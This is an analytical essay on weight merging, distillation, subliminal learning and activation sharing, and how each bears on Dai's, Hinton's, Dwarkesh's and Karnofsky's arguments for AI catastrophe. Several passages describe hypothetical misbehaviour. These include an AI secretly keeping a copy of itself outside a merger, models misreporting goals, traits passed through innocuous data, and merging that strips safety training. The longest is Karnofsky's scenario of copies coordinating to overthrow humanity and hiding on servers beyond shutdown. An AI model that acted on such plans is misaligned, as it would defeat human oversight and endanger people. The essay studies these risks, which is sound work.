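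Dai replied that self-improving AIs will probably end up with an explicit representation of their values, because it protects them from drift and manipulation. He wrote that even without one, they could negotiate and jointly build successors with compromise values. The nearest human equivalent he could think of was having and raising children together. Another commenter suggested keeping both neural networks, having each one score every situation, and adding up the scores. This ensemble of values would, like other ensembles, work for networks of any size and architecture.

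All these proposals require each AI to check that a neural network has the goals it is supposed to have. Human developers can't yet do this reliably for their own models. AIs that are good enough at it could probably merge, but they would also have solved much of the alignment problem. An AI might also secretly keep a copy of itself, with some money, outside the merger, which is much easier for a program than for a person. So Dai's argument seems plausible for AIs far more capable than today's and weak for current ones.

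### Copies that already share goals

Copies of one AI don't need to agree on a compromise. Dai (2019) argued in a second post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, that companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. A company whose workers are all copies of one AGI, aligned to its chief executive, would avoid almost all the costs of people wanting different things, so it could grow much larger. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under one AGI and outcompete those that did not.

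Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found this compelling but thought it left out other costs. In his experience of large companies, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too big and complicated to understand, not that he disagreed with it. Copies with identical goals would still have to tell each other what they know. Dai answered that such a company could run its divisions almost as separate firms and step in only where they gain from working together. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest are probably the larger cost. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination" and had never told him which other factors he meant.

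Averaging weights might reduce the burden Shah pointed to, since each copy would get what the others had learned without reading reports. But Dai's argument requires only copying and some way for the copies to keep the same goals as they take on different jobs.

The last condition may be harder to meet than it sounds. Dai compared AGIs with the emulations of human brains that Carl Shulman had discussed in a paper. An employer of emulations has to choose between copying one person, so that all workers share the same values, and copying the best person for each job. Dai thought that copies of an AGI could specialise and probably still keep the same values. But if they specialise through fine-tuning, there is some evidence that their values could change. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that training language models on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make them misbehave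 on unrelated questions. A copy that has spent months working as a lawyer might therefore end up with somewhat different values.

### Interpolating between rewards

The experiments closest to merging goals use models fine-tuned from one base to satisfy different preferences. Developers often fine-tune a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a second model called a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users may want things that conflict, such as short answers and complete ones. Developers usually train on a weighted mix of rewards for these preferences, but this requires a new training run for each mix.

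In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed rewarded soups as a cheaper alternative. With two rewards, a developer fine-tunes one copy of the base model on the first reward, which gives weights θ₁, and another on the second, which gives θ₂. Any mixture then needs no further training:

θ_λ = (1 − λ) θ₁ + λ θ₂

A user who cares mostly about the first reward picks a λ near 0. Ramé and colleagues tried this on text tasks such as summarising and answering questions, image tasks such as captioning, and teaching a simulated body to move. The averaged models still worked, and as λ changed they shifted smoothly from favouring one reward to favouring the other. Their trade-offs were close to those of models trained directly on mixed rewards.

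A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose the first reward falls with the squared distance from θ₁, so that R₁ = −‖θ − θ₁‖², and the second falls in the same way from θ₂. To find the best weights for the mixed reward (1 − λ)R₁ + λR₂, set its gradient to zero:

(1 − λ)(θ − θ₁) + λ(θ − θ₂) = 0

The solution is θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, which is exactly the interpolated model.

Real rewards differ in how sharply they fall as the weights move away from their best values. For the two courier branches that disagreed about one weight, the second branch's loss rose nine times as steeply as the first's, so averaging gave w = 4 where joint training gave 5.6. The average is the best choice for someone who counts the first branch's loss at 90% and the second's at 10%. With a single weight, interpolation therefore finds only good compromises, though not at the λ one would expect. With many weights, it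 can miss the best compromises, because the rewards may fall sharply in different directions.

This does blend dispositions, and it is the closest practical equivalent of Dai's weighted average, since λ serves much the same purpose as w. But the developers choose λ, not the models. Neither copy had a goal of its own to protect, and the method works only because both copies came from the same base model.

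Combining objectives has become a common enough purpose that Song and Zheng count preference alignment among the main applications of merging. Other merges combine objectives without anyone planning it. Hitit and colleagues merged public fine-tunes partly because their training objectives might overlap or conflict. But they measured only accuracy on benchmarks, so their results don't show which models' preferences the merged model kept.

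### Safety training in merged models

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. In 2024, Hasan Hammoud and colleagues merged models with good and poor safety training and found that popular merging methods passed on the poor behaviour along with the useful skills. A single unsafe parent could make the merged model much less safe than its safe parent.

Dilution probably explains part of this. Safety training changes the base model's weights as any other training does, so averaging a safety-trained model with one that never had such training halves that change. The merged model may then comply with harmful requests, just as averaged adapters lost their facts, even if the unsafe parent contributed no harmful tendency. Testing only the merged model's skills would not reveal the problem.

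Hammoud and colleagues' remedy was to treat safety as one of the skills to preserve. They generated examples of safe answers and used them, along with examples from each specialist model's subject, to set the merging weights. This should work if the people merging the models know which behaviour they want to keep, and here too humans choose the compromise.

Merging can also make models safer. Hitit and colleagues cite several studies in which weight averaging made models more robust to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. This is consistent with the results on model soups, where averaging removed the quirks of individual training runs. Merging presumably improves safety when the parents share the safe behaviour and differ only in their weak spots, and harms it when one of them lacks that behaviour.

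### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also transfer dispositions, even when the training data seem to have nothing to do with them. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this as subliminal learning. According to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, who repeated the experiment, it works as follows:

1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
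2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. Ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

The student sometimes names cats far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and less consistently in Qwen2.5, an open model with seven billion weights. The effect generally didn't appear when the teacher and student came from different base models. This suggests that the numbers don't carry a message about cats that any reader could decode.

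Cloud and colleagues also proved a result about why the shared base matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student start from, and let L be a loss that is low when a model has the trait. The teacher acquires the trait by taking a small step Δ_T = −ε∇L(θ₀), where ε is the step size. On any unrelated input, its output changes by about JΔ_T, where J is a matrix that gives the rate at which each weight changes each output. The student then takes a step, of size η, to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's:

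Δ_S = η Jᵀ J Δ_T

The student's step changes the trait loss by about

∇L · Δ_S = −(η/ε) ‖JΔ_T‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's trait loss falls or stays the same for any input. If the student had started from other weights, a different matrix would replace the first J. The expression would then no longer be a square, so it could be positive or negative.

For example, suppose a base model's answers to number questions depend on the sum of two weights, p + q, and its enthusiasm for cats depends on p alone. Training the teacher to like cats raises p by 1, which also raises its answers to number questions by 1. A student that learns to match those answers raises p and q by 0.5 each, so its enthusiasm for cats increases half as much as the teacher's did. In another base model, enthusiasm for cats might depend on a weight that number questions don't use, and matching the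 teacher's answers wouldn't change the student's enthusiasm for cats.

The theorem covers one small training step and guarantees only that the student doesn't move away from the trait. It also assumes that the teacher got its trait through training. In the experiment above, the teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its instructions, so the proof doesn't strictly apply.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They fine-tuned with adapters of different ranks. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred best at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found the effect in a small Gemma model but not in Llama 3.1.

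The effect also depends on the system prompt, a short text placed before the conversation that tells the model, for example, its name. The table shows how often students with rank-32 adapters mentioned wolves when their teacher loved wolves.

| System prompt during fine-tuning | Tested as "Qwen" (%) | Tested with no system prompt (%) | Tested as "ChatGPT" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
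| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The student shows a strong preference for wolves only when the test uses the system prompt from its training. The other figures in each column are similar, so they probably reflect how often the model mentions wolves under that prompt anyway. When Nief and colleagues switched the adapter on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its system prompt, most of the effect returned. The student seems to have learned to behave like the teacher when it sees that word.

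Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning an artifact of the adapter method, which seems right for the open models they tested. That claim may be too strong for the OpenAI models, where Cloud and colleagues got consistent results, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nief and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which Morgulis and Hewitt passed traits on more consistently by giving the teacher a trained steering vector, a list of numbers added to its internal representations.

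If the effect is robust in larger models, it would matter for the central-model claim, because a central AI that trained on its copies' work could pick up dispositions they had acquired on the job. A human who read every line of the data might find nothing wrong. The effect occurs between models that share a base model, as the copies and the central AI would.

### What a test of Dai's argument would need

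Models from one lineage can blend their dispositions, lose them when averaged, or pass them on through data. In every case, the dispositions came from fine-tuning or an instruction, and people decided how to combine them. The models did not negotiate, check each other's goals, or risk a loss from a bad deal.

A direct test would start with two models from different developers, each trained to pursue its own goal in a simulated economy. The researchers would let them communicate and jointly specify the training of a successor, then transfer both models' resources to it. They would measure how well the successor served each goal compared with the two models trading, and whether either model tried to cheat by misreporting its goal or withholding resources. Current models could attempt a small version, since it only requires them to write training data and reward rules. A successful merger would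 still be weak evidence about how AIs would behave if they had strong reasons to deceive each other.

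## What arguments for AI catastrophe need from merging

Some arguments for AI catastrophe start with AIs no cleverer than the best people, which become dangerous because they are digital, so developers can run many copies and combine what the copies learn. Weight merging is one way to combine what they learn, but it often loses much of what each copy knew. One can test how much an argument depends on merging by removing its premise about merging and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

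### Shared learning

The abstract of Hinton's 2023 talk gets from averaged weight changes to a loss of human control in a few sentences. The steps are roughly these:

1. Thousands of copies of one model can learn from different data and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes.
2. A digital model can therefore learn thousands of times more than any one person.
3. Backpropagation scales better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.
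4. Digital AI is therefore probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.
5. If a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people probably couldn't stop it.

Hinton suggests that digital intelligences should be less susceptible to religion and wars, because they are immortal and did not evolve. He doesn't predict that they will want control, but he concludes that the most urgent research question is how to make sure they never want to take over.

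Averaging gradients at every step is enough for the second premise, so copies don't need to learn apart for a long time and merge later. Hinton's argument therefore relies on averaging as an engineering method, which works in this form. The poor results with merged specialists and adapters don't count against his argument.

The step from knowledge to intelligence looks weaker. By Hinton's account, chatbots in 2023 already knew thousands of times more than any one person but were not much more intelligent than people. The argument holds only if better learning produces better reasoning as well as more facts, and merging has no bearing on whether it does.

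### A firm of copies

Dwarkesh's essay is about which firms will win in the market. In outline:

1. Once an AI can do basically anything a person can, a firm can copy it into every job, including management.
2. A central AI can absorb what the copies learn at work, so every part of the firm can use what the rest has learned.
3. A firm of copies can reproduce itself with its culture and expertise intact, which a human firm can't do.
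4. Such firms will therefore grow and improve much faster than human firms.

The essay has a section called "Takeover", but it means a takeover of the economy. Dwarkesh doesn't think that one giant firm is inevitable either. A firm's internal plans need an outside measure of success, which markets supply through profits and losses, and a firm that grows too large may drift away from what customers want. An argument for catastrophe has to add further premises:

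5. The AIs that run these firms have, or develop, goals that people don't share.
6. The owners can't detect this or can't correct it.
7. AIs that control most of the economy can stop people from taking control back.

Dwarkesh comes closest to the sixth premise. He expects a worse conflict between the AIs that run a firm, "who suddenly know everything", and its shareholders, who know roughly nothing. But he presents this as a problem for investors, and the essay doesn't include the fifth or seventh premise.

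Without the second premise, the first and third still give the firm a large advantage. Dwarkesh cites historical evidence that the size of a population is the main influence on how fast it comes up with ideas, and copying alone supplies the population. The firm would lose his "perfect knowledge transfer", so the copies would have to learn from one another through reports, as employees do now, though they would read and write much faster. If copies are as good as the best human workers and cost less, the firm would still outcompete human firms, but it would gain less from experience as it grew.

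### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. He sets aside why AIs might want to defeat humanity and asks only whether they could. Many earlier writers had imagined a superintelligence that invents new weapons or manipulates people. Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities would be enough:

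1. Developers will build an AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that a person working remotely can do.
2. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so the computers that trained it can run several hundred million copies for about a year.
3. The copies can earn money, rent more hardware and find more efficient ways to run themselves, so their number could reach billions.
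4. The AIs coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity.
5. They can find places to run where people can't shut them down, for example by recruiting human allies to rent servers.
6. A population about as large as humanity, with similar skills and a shared aim, could defeat it.

Karnofsky assumes the fourth premise for the sake of argument and derives the second from a calculation. He supposes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or 300 million copies for one year. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

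The number of copies depends on the two estimates. If running a copy took a hundred times as much computation, there would be about three million copies, the size of a large army, until they could pay for more hardware. Karnofsky says he chose figures that give fewer copies than the central estimates in the report he drew on would.

None of these premises is about merging. Karnofsky discusses how the AIs would coordinate only in a footnote, where he suggests that they could open email accounts and write to each other. This is enough for his argument, because people run armies and multinational companies using only speech and writing, and he assumes the AIs are about as capable as people. He discussed the scenario again in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), whose title includes the phrase "even if they're no smarter than humans".

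Karnofsky's figures also show why Hinton's argument depends on some kind of averaging. Training would take 300 million years on hardware that could run only one copy at its normal speed.

### Training one model on every copy's work

Karnofsky's argument doesn't need pooled learning, but Dwarkesh's is weaker without it. The simplest substitute for merging is to collect records of what the copies did, train one model on all of them, and copy the result. Dwarkesh describes something like this in his comparison with Tesla's driving software, which learns from the records of millions of drivers. Commercial chatbots don't appear to update their weights while people use them, so their weights probably reflect use mainly through later training on saved records.

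Repeating the whole of training would take far too much computation. By Karnofsky's figures, it would take as much as running a million copies for 300 years. But a firm could train its existing model further on only the new records. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading or writing it, because training also requires calculating the gradient. One pass through everything a fleet of copies had read and written in a month would therefore take about three months of the fleet's computing power. A pass through only the most useful 1% would take about a day.

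Learning may need more than one pass, so these figures are probably too low. But averaging wouldn't avoid this computation, since each copy would have to calculate gradients from its own records before averaging. It usually wouldn't reduce the data sent either, since a copy's transcript is much smaller than a large model's weights. Averaging mainly helps when the records are private or the chips are far apart.

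There is direct evidence that one model can learn several specialists' jobs. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two sets of specialists from one base model. One set covered maths, following instructions and querying databases. The other covered household chores in a text-based game, shopping on a simulated website and querying databases. They also trained one model per set on all of that set's tasks. With an eight-billion-weight base model, these combined models recovered 102% and 100% of the specialists' gains over the base, so they were about as good as each specialist at its own job.

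### Distilling specialists into one model

A firm may still want specialists, since separate teams can develop them in parallel. Xie and colleagues compared four kinds of distillation for bringing the specialists' skills back into one model, called the student. In the simplest, each specialist solves problems and the student trains on its successful solutions. Another kind uses the same solutions but also trains the student to match the probability the specialist gave each possible next token. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and at each token it moves its probabilities for the next token towards those the specialist would have given. The fourth kind is a compromise for tasks with several steps, in which the student writes each response but the earlier steps come from the specialist's records.

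In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested on-policy distillation with specialists that had moved much further from their base, a 35-billion-weight Qwen model that the team had already given additional training. Each of six specialists went through large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, whereas Xie and colleagues had used only reinforcement learning.

| Share of the specialists' gains recovered (%) | Xie and colleagues, mixed skills | Xie and colleagues, three agent tasks | Liang and colleagues, six specialists |
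|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on all the tasks | 102 | 100 | Not reported |
| Best weight merge | 99 | 99 | 42 |
| Distillation | About 97 | About 98 | 97 |

Merging matched distillation when the specialists had stayed close to the base but did much worse when they had not. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that merges fail once specialists have changed too much. Distillation worked in both cases, although an ordinary version of the on-policy method recovered only 30% in Liang and colleagues' test. To reach 97%, they trained the student mainly on questions that a specialist answered correctly and the base did not. They also weighted the specialists equally and added a frozen copy of the starting model as a teacher to keep the student from losing what it already knew.

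The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists scored 73.67 on average and the base model scored 70.10, so the difference between recovering 42% and 97% of that gain is about two points. Most of the tests are also internal to Kuaishou, the Chinese video company where several of the researchers work, so outsiders can't check them.

Merging did help as a first step. Liang and colleagues started the student from the average of the base model and all six specialists, which made its likely next tokens more similar to each specialist's. In a separate test, *No Pain, More Gain* (2026) compared a merged starting point with a lightly fine-tuned one. With a four-billion-weight model, the student recovered 86.9% of the specialists' gains when it started from the merged model and 59.0% when it started from the fine-tuned one.

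Several companies already use distillation in this way. Xie and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models trained with the on-policy method, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 among those trained on specialists' solutions. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the on-policy method took 15 to 23 times as much training computation as the other method and was no more accurate.

### Distilling across architectures

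Distillation also works between models with different designs. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, used this to combine three models from different developers, Llama 2, OpenLLaMA and MPT, each with about seven billion weights. Their method, FuseLLM, works as follows:

1. Give all three models the same passage of ordinary text, and record the probability that each assigns to every possible next token.
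2. Match up the tokens, since the models split text differently.
3. Pick the model that predicted the passage best.
4. Train a copy of Llama 2 to predict the passage and, with a smaller weight, to match the chosen model's probabilities.

Suppose the next word in a passage is "Paris" and three models give it probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so their losses are 0.69, 0.36 and 0.11. If the third model also has the lowest loss over the whole passage, the student learns from its full list of probabilities. This list contains more information than the correct word alone, such as that "Lyon" was a more reasonable guess than "banana".

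Training took about 33 hours on eight graphics cards and used 1.8 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the amount Llama 2 was originally trained on. Wan and colleagues report that the resulting model beat each of the three originals on most of 42 tasks in reasoning, common sense and programming. This is better evidence that models of different origins can be combined than any result from weight averaging. But training started from Llama 2, generally the strongest of the three, so the test is closer to improving one model with help from two others than to pooling three equal bodies of knowledge.

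Wan and colleagues noted that the choice of training text could matter a great deal. *FuseChat* (2024), which extends the method to chatbots, also describes building a small but varied dataset as a central difficulty. The student can't learn something that only one teacher knows if no passage in the training text touches on it. A central AI that used this method would therefore need some idea of what its copies had learned before it could ask them about it.

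### Text and shared files

AIs can also pool what they know by writing it down, which requires no training. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in one incident had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, pooling their findings without merging weights.

Text can be much better than merging for sharing facts, as it was in Rakotonirina and colleagues' tests. But every copy has to read the text each time it needs it, which takes a lot of computation in a large population. Suppose a million copies each write a thousand-token note every day. The notes would total a billion tokens, and if every copy read all of them, the population would read 10¹⁵ tokens a day. Training one model on a day's notes would take about as much computation as reading three billion tokens, and every copy of that model would have what it learned.

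Search reduces the waste, since a copy repairing a pump needs only the notes about pumps. But search helps only if the copy knows what to look for and the lesson is easy to put into words. An experienced negotiator may be unable to explain in a note how she knows when to stop pushing, and an AI may have the same trouble.

### Passing internal activations

An AI can also send another AI the numbers it computed while reading a text. For each token, every layer of a transformer stores a key and a value, which the model uses when processing later tokens to determine what to draw on from earlier ones. These stored keys and values, called the KV cache, serve as the model's working memory of the text. A second copy of the same model can load the cache and continue as if it had read the text itself.

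*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which several copies of one model take roles such as planner and critic and pass on their working memory. The copies reason in internal numbers, and only the last one writes an answer in words. Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6% higher than that of single models and copies that exchange text, with at least 70% fewer output tokens and about four times the speed.

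In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether the gains come from what the memory contains. They gave one copy four made-up facts, each linking a name to a signal word, and asked another copy which name went with a given word. The second copy always answered correctly when it had the first copy's memory. When it had a memory containing irrelevant facts, it was right about a quarter of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four names.

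They then ran LatentMAS on standard maths and science questions, which the receiving copy could often solve alone, and replaced each memory with one from a different question. For the Qwen models, this changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points, the average gain over exchanging text that Zou and colleagues had claimed. On medical questions, blanking the memory lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but swapping it lowered accuracy by only 0.4. Much of the benefit on those questions therefore came from receiving some well-formed memory, whatever it was about.

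Activations can carry knowledge perfectly between copies, but plain text did just as well in the same test of made-up facts. The clear advantage of activations is speed. Like any message, a transferred memory leaves the weights unchanged, so the receiver loses the knowledge when it clears the memory.

Different models arrange their memories differently. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, a model can use another's internal states only if the two have a similar design. Fu, Min and colleagues (*Cache-to-Cache*, 2025) got around this by training a small network for each pair of models to translate one model's memory and add it to the other's. With a tiny Qwen3 model as the receiver, average accuracy was 3 to 5 points higher than when the models exchanged text.

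The Cache-to-Cache paper's own control experiments suggest that little of the gain came from the second model. On a set of elementary science questions, the receiver scored 39.2% alone and 52.6% with the translated memory of a different model. When the receiver's own memory went through the same kind of network, it scored 50.6%. The second model therefore added about 2 of the 13 points, and the rest probably came from training the network. Cheng and colleagues also tested a released version of Cache-to-Cache on their made-up facts, using two larger models. It scored 23%, no better than with irrelevant facts, while passing the facts as text scored almost 100%. They say that this result concerns private facts of this kind and doesn't show that the gains on standard tests are illusory.

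Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, found that some models can share memories with no training. In a few pairs from the Qwen3 family, the memories have the same shape even though one model is larger, so they can be averaged directly. On a set of science questions, a model with four billion weights scored 78.0% alone and 86.6% with an equal mix of its own memory and that of a model twice its size, which scored 85.0% alone. But the main results use the best mix for each test, which makes the method look better than it is. A short text hint also worked better than sending the smaller model's memory to the larger one. Both models had read the same question, so the result is closer to an ensemble of two readers than to one passing the other something it didn't know.

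### Whether the substitutes are good enough

The best argument that merging is unnecessary is that digital minds can spread knowledge without averaging diverged copies. A developer can train one model on everything, or distil its specialists into one student, and copy the result a million times. People can't do this. If one doctor somehow learned all of medicine, every other doctor would still have to spend years at medical school. Even a firm that updated its copies only twice a year would pass on what they had learned far faster than any human profession does. That is enough for Hinton's second premise and most of Dwarkesh's argument, and Karnofsky's argument requires less.

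One objection is that these substitutes are slow and lose information, while the most distinctive part of the arguments relies on fast, complete sharing. A thousand copies that shared every lesson overnight would be something new, but copies that write reports and wait months for an update would resemble a large, well-organised company. Central training has to gather records from every job and weigh them against each other, and those records may not capture a skill. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, a student model recovered only 11% of the specialists' gains when it trained on their correct answers, and 24% when it also learned from their probabilities.

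The objection about unwritten skill is weaker for AIs than for people. A developer can record everything a copy reads and does, and a model can learn from those actions even if the copy can't explain them. Xie and colleagues recovered nearly all of their specialists' gains by training on recorded solutions, and they found that earlier comparisons had underrated this kind of training because they tuned it poorly. Liang and colleagues' low figures may partly reflect poor tuning, or records may stop being enough once specialists have learned a great deal. But their student model did well when the specialists themselves acted as teachers, and a firm would normally still have its specialists.

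Delay is the stronger objection, but it bears mainly on competition between AI firms. A firm that pooled its copies' experience every night could pull ahead of one that did so every six months, and this might decide which came to dominate, though human firms would probably lose to both. The added premises about danger depend more on whether people can see and correct what the AIs want, and slower updates would give people somewhat more time to check each new version.

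In one situation, averaging could do something that the substitutes can't. Karnofsky imagines AIs that have escaped human control and run on scattered, hidden servers. They might have no single data centre in which to train a new model, but they could train together over the internet, as the participants in Covenant-72B did. However, the equipment that each participant needed would be hard to hide. The escaped AIs could also manage without training together, since they would start with all the skills of the original model.

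### Copies of one model and systems from rival developers

A single developer, whose copies share a base model, can average their weights, retrain centrally, distil, pass activations directly, or keep separately trained modules side by side, as FlexOlmo does. Between rival developers' systems, weight averaging and direct sharing of activations mostly can't be used, and the translation networks have not yet been shown to carry private knowledge. That leaves text, which any two systems can exchange, and distillation, which needs access to the other model's outputs.

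Dwarkesh's argument does not depend on rival firms pooling their knowledge. He expects that once labour is easy to copy, a firm's main protection will be its own knowledge and data, so firms would have good reason to guard what their copies learn. Pooling would then mostly happen within each company.

Karnofsky considers the objection that if many companies and governments have powerful AI, they will keep each other in check. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs collectively have goals that differ from people's and are willing to work together, because what matters then is the total number of AIs compared with the number of people. AIs with different makers would have to trust each other, and sharing knowledge wouldn't ensure that, because trust depends on their goals. If they didn't cooperate, the danger would have to come from one developer's copies, which alone would number several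 hundred million by his estimate.
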